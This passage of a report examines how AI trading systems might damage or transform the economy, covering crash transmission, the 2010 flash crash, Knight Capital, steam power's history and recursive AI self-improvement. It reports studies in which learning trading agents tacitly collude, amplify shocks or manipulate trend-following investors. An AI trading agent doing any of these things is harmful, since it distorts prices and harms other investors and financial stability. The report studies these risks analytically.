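Trading systems could also transform the economy by damaging it. A system wouldn't need to make huge profits or develop abilities beyond trading, because even a simple program can sell too much at the wrong moment. But the damage would have to pass through several stages before it affected factories and wages, and it could be stopped at each stage.

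### From sell orders to lost output

Disruption could start with many trading systems selling at once. If a hundred firms train their systems on the same data, or rent the same language model, a piece of news could lead all of them to sell the same shares. Even if each order is small, together they may move the price as much as one enormous order would. Maitrier and colleagues found that trades by unrelated people moved prices in Tokyo just as much as one trader's large order did. Normally, traders who think differently buy when the price gets too low. If too few of them are left, the price keeps falling.

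Falling prices then reduce liquidity, which is the ease of trading without moving the price. Market makers hold few shares of their own, and when prices move violently they tend to widen the gap between their buying and selling prices or stop trading. Exchanges respond to steep falls with circuit breakers, which pause trading. Under US rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous close, and again at 13%, except late in the day. A 20% fall stops trading until the next day. A pause gives people time to look for bargains or switch off a faulty program, but it doesn't help a firm that needs cash by the evening.

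Firms that trade with borrowed money may have to sell even if they think the price is already too low. If prices fall by 2%, a fund that owns $10 of shares for every $1 of its own money loses $0.20, a fifth of its own money. To get back to a 10-to-1 ratio, it has to sell $1.80 of shares, leaving $8. In general, a fund whose assets are L times its own money must sell a fraction of its holdings equal to about L − 1 times the percentage fall.

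This selling pushes prices down further, and the square-root law gives a rough idea of how far. Let f be the initial fall, x the total fall, and h the funds' combined holdings divided by a day's trading volume. With the constant Y set to 1:

x = f + σ√((L − 1) · x · h)

If f and σ are both 2% and L is 10, the total fall is about 3% when the funds hold one day's volume and about 7% when they hold ten days' volume. These are this report's own calculations, and the second applies the law to orders far larger than any that researchers have tested. The size of the fall depends heavily on how much the funds hold and borrow, which has little to do with how capable their AI is.

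Lenders and regulators can limit forced sales by restricting borrowing and requiring reserves. In autumn 2022, funds that UK pension schemes use to manage their risks had to sell government bonds, called gilts, into a falling market. The Bank of England stopped the fall by buying £19.3 billion of gilts, and regulators now require these funds to keep enough cash and easily sold assets to withstand very severe conditions. A milder episode followed in March 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), hedge funds cut their borrowing against gilts by £19 billion, or 21%. Their selling amplified the rise in bond yields, but the market absorbed the sales.

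Trading losses at banks can hurt companies that never trade in financial markets. A bank absorbs losses with its capital (its shareholders' money), and may lend less when it is short of capital. UK banks therefore keep an extra capital buffer, currently 2% of their risk-weighted UK assets. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can reduce this buffer in bad times so that banks keep lending. The central bank can also lend to banks that are short of cash, which saves sound banks from having to sell assets cheaply but doesn't undo their losses.

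Credit can also get more expensive even if no bank loses money. In the weeks after the war began, the average two-year fixed mortgage rate in the UK rose by about 0.8 percentage points, and the number of mortgage products fell from around 8,500 to 7,000. The war, rather than trading, was the main cause, but the episode shows how quickly bond prices affect households.

In the last stage, companies cancel investments and households spend less, which reduces output. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that a sharp fall in AI companies' share prices could lower UK GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points. A crash that began with faulty trading could do similar damage if prices stayed low. Central banks can respond by cutting interest rates, and governments by spending more, though high public debt now limits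 many governments' ability to do so.

### Two failures of simple programs

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered very quickly. The main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, explained the crash that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 pm, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The fund manager's algorithm set the rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

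The flaw was that volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At the worst moment, buy orders for it totaled about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety system paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover.

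By then individual shares were also affected. Many firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so far, which left some shares with almost no real buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from prices moments earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By about 3 pm most prices had returned to sensible levels. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest, but ended the day down only 3.2%. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing.

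The failure of Knight Capital, a market maker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, began when a technician failed to copy new code to one of the firm's eight servers, according to the SEC's order of October 2013. On 1 August 2012, customers' orders to that server set off an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function didn't register that the orders had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly.

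Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. (Davey (2017), in *The Financial World of AI*, gives an earlier figure of $440 million, nearly four times the firm's profit for 2011.) In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight did over half the trading. Investors rescued the firm within days with $400 million, a competitor acquired it the next year, and the SEC fined it $12 million.

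The proposer in the 2020 dispute assumed that a trading firm could limit its losses by capping the loss on each trade. Knight's loss came from millions of small orders, and the SEC found that the firm had no adequate control on its total exposure.

Neither event caused a recession, and the US economy grew in both 2010 and 2012. The flash crash went no further than falling liquidity, because buyers could see that one cent a share was an absurd price for a large company, and they returned within minutes. Knight's losses fell mainly on its own shareholders. Neither program learned from experience, and a modern AI might have avoided their mistakes. But if AI traders had been right for years, people might mistake a fall that the AI had caused for a response to real news, and wait before buying.

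### Why learning systems might be worse

In his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, discussed "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose and carry out trading strategies. He recalled an image-recognition network that correctly identified a panda, then confidently called it a gibbon after researchers made changes too small for people to see. A tiny change in prices might similarly switch a trading network from "buy" to "strong sell", and its human managers would struggle to tell whether it had made an error or noticed something they had missed.

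To explore the risks, Hall imagined two such agents. The first, Val, learns what assets are worth and trades when their prices differ from that value. If Val does better than human traders for years, investors move their money to systems like it, and the humans leave the market. Prices get more accurate, but each dollar invested earns less because so much money follows the same strategy, and firms borrow more to keep their returns up. Then an event occurs that was not in the training data. Hall saw this as a repeat of 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, nearly collapsed after Russia's financial crisis and the US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

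The second agent, Flo, studies other traders instead of assets. It could learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and so learn to make a shock worse. People might not notice this beforehand, because the behaviour would appear only once a shock began.

Hall described the first danger, that AI traders would all behave alike, as his intuition. He argued that people trade differently partly because each can take in only so much information. Once firms agreed on the best kind of model and it could read everything, they would have no reason to pay for alternatives. He also accepted that AI traders might be as varied as people, and that new models might make markets more diverse at first.

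Price impact gives firms a reason to use different forecasts. By the earlier estimate, each of ten firms that trade on the same forecast earns only about 3% of what one firm would earn alone, so a firm gains a lot by finding a forecast that nobody else has. But firms can't always tell when others are using similar strategies. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied one such case in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* Several computer-driven funds, which had each developed similar strategies in secret, made heavy losses over a few days, while the share market as a whole hardly moved. Most likely, one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry and pushed down the prices of what the others owned.

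### What learning agents do in simulated markets

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested whether AI investors would start a run on a mutual fund. Several independent agents own shares in the fund, and each decides whether to stay invested or redeem its shares for cash. Redeeming guarantees a small payment, while staying can pay more but pays nothing if the fund defaults. The researchers varied the underlying strength of the investment and compared two kinds of agent.

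Some agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Such an agent keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and adjusts it after every attempt. In a game with a single repeated decision, the rule amounts to:

new estimate = (1 − k) × old estimate + k × latest payment

Here k, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the latest result. All of the Q-learning agents redeemed, even when strong fundamentals gave them no reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after the cat that burns itself once and never goes near a stove again.

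In a made-up example, suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying invested pays 1.5 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. Staying is the better choice because it pays 1.35 on average. But if k is 0.5, a single default cuts an accurate estimate of 1.35 to 0.675. The agent then prefers to redeem, and because it rarely stays invested after that, it gets few chances to correct its estimate.

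The other agents were language models, which reasoned from a written description of the game instead of learning by trial and error. They never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. When fundamentals were middling, some redeemed and others didn't, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Economic theory allows either everyone to stay or everyone to redeem in this case, because each agent does best by doing what the others do. The models formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When the researchers gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fundamentals, their beliefs became more alike and they took the same action. The Q-learning agents didn't respond to such information.

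Real funds do face runs of this kind, because investors who leave early can get a better price than those who leave late. The agents are much less realistic, because no human could overrule them and a firm would probably notice that a system which always sold good investments was making very little money. Hall also cites a survey by the Dutch market regulator, which found that trading firms used machine learning widely but mostly in simple forms such as linear regression. The firms saw reinforcement learning as promising for the future. So the result for language models, where the danger was unpredictability rather than panic, may be more relevant to the systems that firms are now adopting.

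Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji looked at collusion in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024). They started from Kyle's 1985 model, in which traders with private information hide their orders among those of people who trade for other reasons. They replaced the informed traders with Q-learning agents that traded against each other over and over. Collusion here means trading less aggressively than competitors normally would, so that the price reveals less and everyone's information stays profitable for longer. The natural scale for it runs from 0, when profits are what competition would allow, to 1, when they match those of a perfect cartel:

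collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In some settings the agents came close to 1, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. How they did it depended on the noise in the market, meaning how much the price moved for reasons unrelated to their trading. With little noise, each agent held back as long as the price stayed where it should be, and traded aggressively if the price suggested another agent had cheated. With a lot of noise, the agents learned to be too cautious. In both cases, prices became less informative and liquidity fell.

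A few similar agents can easily learn such behaviour in a simulated market, because nothing changes and no new competitor arrives to undercut them. Still, other researchers have found something similar. At a conference in May 2026, recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the economist Thierry Foucault described an experiment in which algorithms learning to price an asset typically stopped learning before they reached the competitive price. He and his colleagues could easily describe what the algorithms did but found it very hard to predict. Collusion of this kind would make a crash more likely to spread, because prices fall further when the market is less liquid, though it would not cause a crash by itself.

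Dou and Goldstein's newer work comes closer to Hall's second agent. It concerns "positive-feedback" investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these investors. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann described the basic strategy in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1990). Speculators buy on good news and push the price above what the news justifies. Positive-feedback investors see the rise and buy, and the speculators sell to them before the price drops back.

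This resembles real markets in one important respect, which is that some large funds follow trends by fairly predictable rules. Real markets also contain investors who would sell once a share was clearly overpriced, but they may not have enough money to stop the rise. Trading systems may be able to learn other forms of manipulation too. Davey reports that a team led by the computer scientist Michael Wellman reproduced spoofing in laboratory models, partly to learn how to detect it.

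Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT who spoke on the same panel as Foucault, simulated AI traders that watch the whole market and adapt to one another. Once they made up about 6% of the market, prices quickly began to move together, and one crisis followed another. Kedrosky called this work purely experimental. Ordinary algorithms have handled more than half of US share trading for years without such results, so the 6% threshold probably depends on how closely the simulated traders watch and respond to each other.

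In another experiment, Kedrosky gave language models thinly disguised versions of seven financial shocks, from the Great Depression to recent interest-rate scares. The models tended to overreact to trivial events and underreact to real crises. Models like these would be unlikely to start a panic, but a firm that trusted them might hold investments bought with borrowed money until its lenders forced it to sell.

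### How the official view has changed

The Financial Policy Committee's assessment of March 2026 reported that the Bank of England had found little evidence of firms using advanced AI for core trading and investment decisions. Firms had judged that the risks outweighed the gains because such systems were too hard to interpret and predict. The Committee expected this judgement to change, possibly quite suddenly, as the technology improved. It also worried that firms deciding whether to use AI agents might ignore harm to others, such as markets becoming more prone to sharp movements. If they did, commercial pressure might not be enough to make trading AI safe.

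The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms about their use of agents in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that completed the survey in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Some 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all financial work, not just trading. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that they describe the firms that took part rather than the whole industry.

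In November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He had raised largely the same concerns in 2024, but the Committee itself had become somewhat more worried by then. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks later, the Bank of England cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter, the Committee still considered agents' use in the most important financial functions to be limited, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. It also recognised that agents could cause harm together even if each one worked exactly as its makers intended.

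The same Financial Stability Report describes recent market stress that had little to do with AI agents. Hedge funds that were reducing their borrowing helped push up French government bond yields, but the effect on other markets, including gilts, was limited. Share prices also fell, by about 4 to 6% on the main indices over three months, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The safeguards held in both cases, though neither was a severe crisis.

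Officials are now considering new safeguards. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. Hall had earlier called for a kill switch at each firm. The flash crash suggests a problem with that approach, because many firms' systems switched themselves off at the same moment, which removed buyers while others could still sell. A market-wide pause avoids this because it stops selling as well as buying.

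The danger may also come from AI outside trading. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that AI agents acting for ordinary bank customers could speed up a bank run, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. An agent might move its owner's savings within seconds of a worrying headline. The shock would then hit banks directly rather than through falling share prices and forced sales, and a stock exchange's circuit breakers would not stop it.

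### How long the damage would last

A market failure that got past all the safeguards could do lasting harm. Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena studied 190 countries in *Growth Dynamics* (2008) and found that output usually doesn't catch up after a financial crisis. Banking crises lowered output by about 7.5%, and ten years later countries had regained less than one percentage point of the loss. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2009 similarly found that, across 88 banking crises, output was on average about 10% below its earlier trend seven years later. Output did not return to that trend, although growth eventually recovered to its old rate.

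In the middle half of the IMF's cases, output after the crisis ranged from 26% below the old trend to 6% above it. Christina Romer and David Romer found only moderate average losses in advanced countries in *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries* (2017). The estimates may also overstate the losses caused by finance, because crises often follow booms, which make the earlier trend look better than it was, and the bad news that sets off a crisis might have reduced output anyway.

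Even so, a permanent loss of 10% would come to about $10 trillion a year for the world, ten times the profit we estimated earlier for a trader with nearly perfect foresight in US shares. A trading system whose failure set off a global banking crisis could therefore destroy much more than it could ever earn.

The loss would still be small compared with the industrial revolution. If output normally grows by 2% a year, permanently losing 10% of it sets an economy back about five years. The industrial revolution eventually raised income per person more than tenfold. Undoing even a tenfold rise would take about 22 such crises, each removing a tenth of what was left, with no growth in between. (Both calculations are this report's own.) After a single crisis, people would be poorer than they might have been, but they would have the same technology and do much the same kinds of work.

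The Great Depression was far deeper than a typical crisis. US output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, yet by 1936 it was back at its 1929 level, though unemployment was still high. The political effects lasted much longer, since the slump in Germany helped bring the Nazis to power. If a crash caused by AI transformed the world, it would more plausibly do so through politics or war than through lost output alone. The trading systems would then be only one cause among several, as the crash of 1929 was. Bank failures, the gold standard and bad policy did much to turn that crash into a depression.

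## Which conditions would let effects spread from one industry

A financial crisis can spread from the markets to the whole economy because nearly every company and household depends on credit. It is harder for an improvement to spread that far. Five conditions largely decide whether it can. The list is this report's own, based on the economics of growth:

- many other industries use what the industry produces;
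- people spend more on its product as the price falls;
- its product speeds up invention in other fields;
- its gains lead to better AI, and so to further gains;
- the work that people still have to do doesn't hold back the total.

An industry might transform the economy without meeting all five conditions. Wide use and growing demand make a single improvement worth more, while faster invention and better AI can produce a series of improvements. Slow human work can limit any of these effects.

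### What would have to change in trading

Companies in almost every industry look at market prices when they raise money or buy a competitor. But managers learn little about their own businesses from share prices, so trading doesn't have much influence on what companies do. It would have more if companies let markets guide decisions that managers now make themselves. For example, a carmaker could open a prediction market on whether a new battery will work, and build the battery factory only if traders expected success. But the carmaker would have to show traders its plans, and its competitors would see them too.

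People would spend more on trading as it got cheaper only if its elasticity of substitution rose above one, which would probably require new things to trade. If contracts cost almost nothing, a family might insure itself against a fall in local house prices, or a nurse against a fall in nurses' wages. The economist Robert Shiller proposed such markets in the early 1990s, but the few that exist are still tiny.

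Trading firms could speed up invention by giving researchers their forecasts of which projects will succeed. But a firm that expects to profit from a forecast will keep it secret at least until it has made its trades. After that, it could sell the forecast, which would make the firm partly a research company.

A trading firm can also spend its profits on computing power to improve its AI. Its computing power would grow at a rising percentage rate only if each doubling improved the firm's edge by more than 26%. Profit grows with the cube of the edge, and 1.26³ is about 2, so the firm would then more than double its profit and could add computing power more than twice as fast. This is the report's own calculation, and it assumes that the square-root law holds and that the firm spends a fixed share of its profit on computers. Trading firms don't publish the figures needed to check whether any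 of them meets this threshold. Even if one did meet it, the growth would end, because forecast accuracy has a limit and competitors also buy computers.

The need for human work would be the hardest obstacle to remove, because most of that work is done outside trading. A more accurate price might show that a factory is worth building, but people would still have to find a site, get permits and put up the walls. Other industries would have to automate too, and trading alone can't cause that.

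### How the steam engine spread

The steam engine also started out with one main use. Thomas Savery marketed an engine for draining mines in 1698, and Thomas Newcomen built a much more practical one in 1712, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *The steam engine*. Newcomen's engine sprayed cold water into a cylinder of steam, which condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum. Air pressure then pushed the piston down, and a beam connected to the piston lifted the pump rod. The engine burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, which mattered less at a coal mine, where fuel was cheap, than almost anywhere else.

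Several technical changes made steam useful in other industries. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot and coal use fell to 12.5 pounds per horsepower-hour. In the 1780s Watt also built engines that turned a wheel and could drive factory machines. Around 1800, Richard Trevithick built high-pressure engines without a condenser, which released used steam into the air. Nuvolari explains in *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850* that they burned about 25% more coal than Watt's, but they were compact and cheaper to install. Engineers could put a compact engine on wheels, which opened up a much larger market despite the higher coal use.

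Skills and prices mattered as well. The Economic History Society's *British engineering skills in the age of steam* counts little more than a dozen engineers erecting engines between 1706 and 1775, and at least 60 in the last quarter of the century. High-pressure engines didn't pay in textile mills until the early 1840s, when a better boiler became available. In a typical mill near Manchester, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

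These costs come from Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, a study of how much steam added to British growth. Economists call a technology "general purpose" if it starts with much room for improvement and ends up with many uses, often in combination with other inventions. The term is older than general-purpose AI models and unrelated to them. Crafts adds the growth in steam power per worker, weighted by the engines' share of national income, to the saving from cheaper steam. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of a horsepower fell by £3.90 after inflation. Multiplying that by the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910 gives a saving of £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over the 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

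| Period | Steam's contribution to yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 points |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 points |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 points |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 points |

The figures from 1830 on include railways, which contributed more than factory and mine engines until 1870. Steam added almost nothing for 60 years after Watt's patent because there was so little of it. It didn't supply as much power as water wheels until 1830, when steam engines were still only about 1.5% of Britain's capital. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms hardly used any. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004), the published version of the study, adds steamships and puts the peak of steam's contribution about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Early steamships had to carry so much coal on long voyages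 that they had little room for cargo.

After 1850 steam clearly met the demand condition. Its cost fell by about 70% between 1850 and 1910, but Britain used roughly twenty times as much of it, so total spending rose about sixfold. Some of that increase came from general economic growth and some from new uses. Steam engines' share of national income rose from 0.5% in 1830–1850 to 2.2% in 1870–1910. The engines also drained the coal mines that supplied their fuel, but this feedback loop was never strong enough to make growth speed up without limit.

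The evidence that steam sped up invention is weaker, at least before 1850. Crafts reports that inventors developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other power sources. He allows that steam may have done more for other technologies later in the century, when better engines and cheaper shipping let factories grow larger and more specialised. His estimates exclude these effects.

The history of steam offers some support to both sides of the trading dispute. In 1760 the steam engine only drained mines, but over the next century it spread to other industries because engineers adapted it to other work and its makers sold it to anyone who could pay. A network that forecasts share prices has no obvious second use, and a trading firm would lose money by selling it to competitors. Even at its peak, steam contributed less to Britain's yearly growth than computers and communications equipment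 did to that of the United States between 1974 and 1990. Crafts concludes that it is "surely misconceived" to base an account of nineteenth-century British growth mainly on steam.

### Why AI research is a better candidate

AI research is a small industry, but its product is better AI, which people can use in many other industries and in further AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code themselves from 2021 to 2023, used chatbots for short pieces of it over the next two years, and then began using AI agents to write and edit whole files.

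Almost every technology helps to improve itself a little. Engineers design computer chips on computers, for example. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep speeding up without more researchers or more computers. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. The condition is:

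a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when efficiency rises 1%, with the AI doing the research unchanged. The number b is the percentage by which the pace rises when the AI becomes 1% more capable, and c is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises 1%. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, a is well below one because new ideas get harder to find, so AI has to make up the difference to keep progress from slowing. If a is 0.4, b is 0.2 and c is 2 (invented figures), the total, a + bc, is 0.8. Each improvement then helps with the next, but not enough to offset the added difficulty, and progress gradually slows. If b doubles, the total is 1.2 and progress speeds up.

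To put real numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three factors. The first is how much algorithmic progress a given growth in research effort brings. Both have grown about threefold a year, so this factor is about 1. The second, e, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The third is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a given proportion, which past models put at about 6.5. The condition becomes:

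1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e must be above 0.15

Each extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's researchers would need to have got about 15% more done after switching to it.

Engineers' productivity gains from AI probably didn't reach 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would require a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

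This conclusion depends on uncertain estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort are growing. One cited estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of AI development. If research effort still grew only threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Another cited estimate, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, is 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18%. (This report calculated both thresholds.) Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold lately. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but discoveries aren't, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher.

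Two of the researchers also wrote a short note on the paper for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do. They found none of the evidence for a bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's measurements also show AI taking on more of the research. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it needs independent confirmation. The share is also a poor measure of speed. If 26% of working time went into tasks that Claude could do instantly, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster. But after growing so quickly since February, the share is unlikely to stay at 26%.

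Agents working alone have done less well in tests. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers compete in public. The models started from a record that people had already improved many times, and made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly picks all the fruit it can reach, so its first results are a poor guide to how much it will pick later.

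Even if an AI agent is superb at its own part of the work, the parts it can't improve can limit overall progress. Suppose two steps in training each take half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that step to zero, training still takes half as much as before, and progress then stops until people improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". Shortages of data and of computers for experiments could also end a period of fast progress, as could politics. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

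The feedback may be stronger across the industry than in any one laboratory. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organisations share improvements, research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research is. As an invented example, suppose that 10% better AI at one laboratory leads to a further 7% improvement there and a further 4% at its only rival, and that the same is true in reverse. Neither could sustain the process alone, but if both improve by 10%, each gains 11% in the next round. Trading firms gain little in this way, because they keep their methods secret. (High-Flyer's laboratory, DeepSeek, is an exception because it publishes its models.)

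### Would automated AI research change everything else?

Many people in the AI industry expect AI research to be automated first and the rest of the economy to follow quickly. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that within a year or two each leading American laboratory will grow from a few thousand staff to an effective workforce of tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. These systems would work only on improving AI, but if they succeeded, the systems they built could take on medicine, engineering and every other field. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, calls AI's effect on AI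 research the leading indicator of rapid gains in capability.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon do AI research but doubts that broad ability would quickly follow, mainly because AI systems get good at what they can practise. They can practise programming because the internet is full of code and a computer can check whether a program runs. For most other work, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Many people have written about how to negotiate a business deal, but there is hardly any record of every step in thousands of deals and their results. A model that learns from such writing may get better at giving plausible advice without getting better at negotiating deals.

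Reed argues that even if better algorithms let AI learn from much less data, they wouldn't help where the data don't exist. He also doubts that AI researchers could produce the data in simulations, because they would need to know how customers, voters or enemies behave. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. An AI confined to a data centre could keep raising its test scores while learning little that works outside.

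Reed's argument is strongest if the data centre is isolated, but real laboratories are not. Millions of people use their models, and some customers let the laboratories learn from the results. A firm could also design a model that learns on the job, as a new employee does. Reed thinks automated researchers would struggle to invent a good method for this without varied real problems to test it on. That is a plausible guess, but Cunningham and colleagues regard inventing such a method as one way narrow progress could suddenly become broad.

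Cunningham and colleagues' model distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for AI research to speed itself up. Whether the economy also speeds up depends on how much each algorithmic improvement helps with other work, and on whether that benefit shrinks as algorithms improve. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slow progress in messier work.

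Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, the founders of the company Mechanize, expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work across the economy. Erdil and Barnett make the case in *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025). In official American figures, companies' research accounts for only a small part of recent productivity growth, and better equipment for workers accounts for more. Researchers also do much besides abstract thinking, such as running laboratory equipment and working with colleagues. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too, so research would not have to be automated before the rest of the economy.

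The productivity figures are inconclusive because they describe a world in which researchers are scarce, and because companies' own returns leave out much of what other people gain from an invention. The argument about job content is more convincing, although it applies less well to AI research than to biology, since AI researchers work mostly on computers. Mechanize sells environments for training AI to do office work, so its founders would profit if their forecast came true. Jones and Tonetti's history of automation supports the founders' view, since most past growth came from giving machines new tasks.

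Trading is a poor candidate for spreading effects on either view. If automated AI research drives change everywhere else, a trading firm matters only if it does that research too. If most of the value comes from broad automation, no single industry is enough. By Reed's argument, trading firms do have one advantage, because a market gives a model constant practice against real people whose behaviour is hard to simulate. But this practice mostly teaches the model to predict prices, and a trading firm would still need other sources of practice to teach it other work.

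### How many narrow systems could add up

Many narrow systems together might transform the economy even if no single one can. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources. One might translate documents, another design a circuit and a third find errors in the design. Some services would develop new ones. If a company needed a system to inspect bridges, for example, it would describe the task, and these development services would collect the data, train the system and test it.

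Once new services were quick and cheap to create, the whole collection could do almost anything people wanted, even if each one had narrow abilities and permissions. AI would still speed up AI research, but in Drexler's account many separate tools and teams would do this work, and no single system would have to rewrite itself or pursue its own goals. A trading system would be an ordinary service in this collection, and the development services would matter far more because they meet the conditions on invention and better AI.

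Since 2019, developers have turned to general-purpose models because knowledge from one task often helps with another. But companies often deploy these models much as Drexler described, with a limited task and limited permissions. His account does not resolve the practical difficulty of coordinating thousands of services.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, make coordination the centre of an economic model. They first show how specialists can add up. Each worker has a score for coding and a score for writing, and a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores:

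competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

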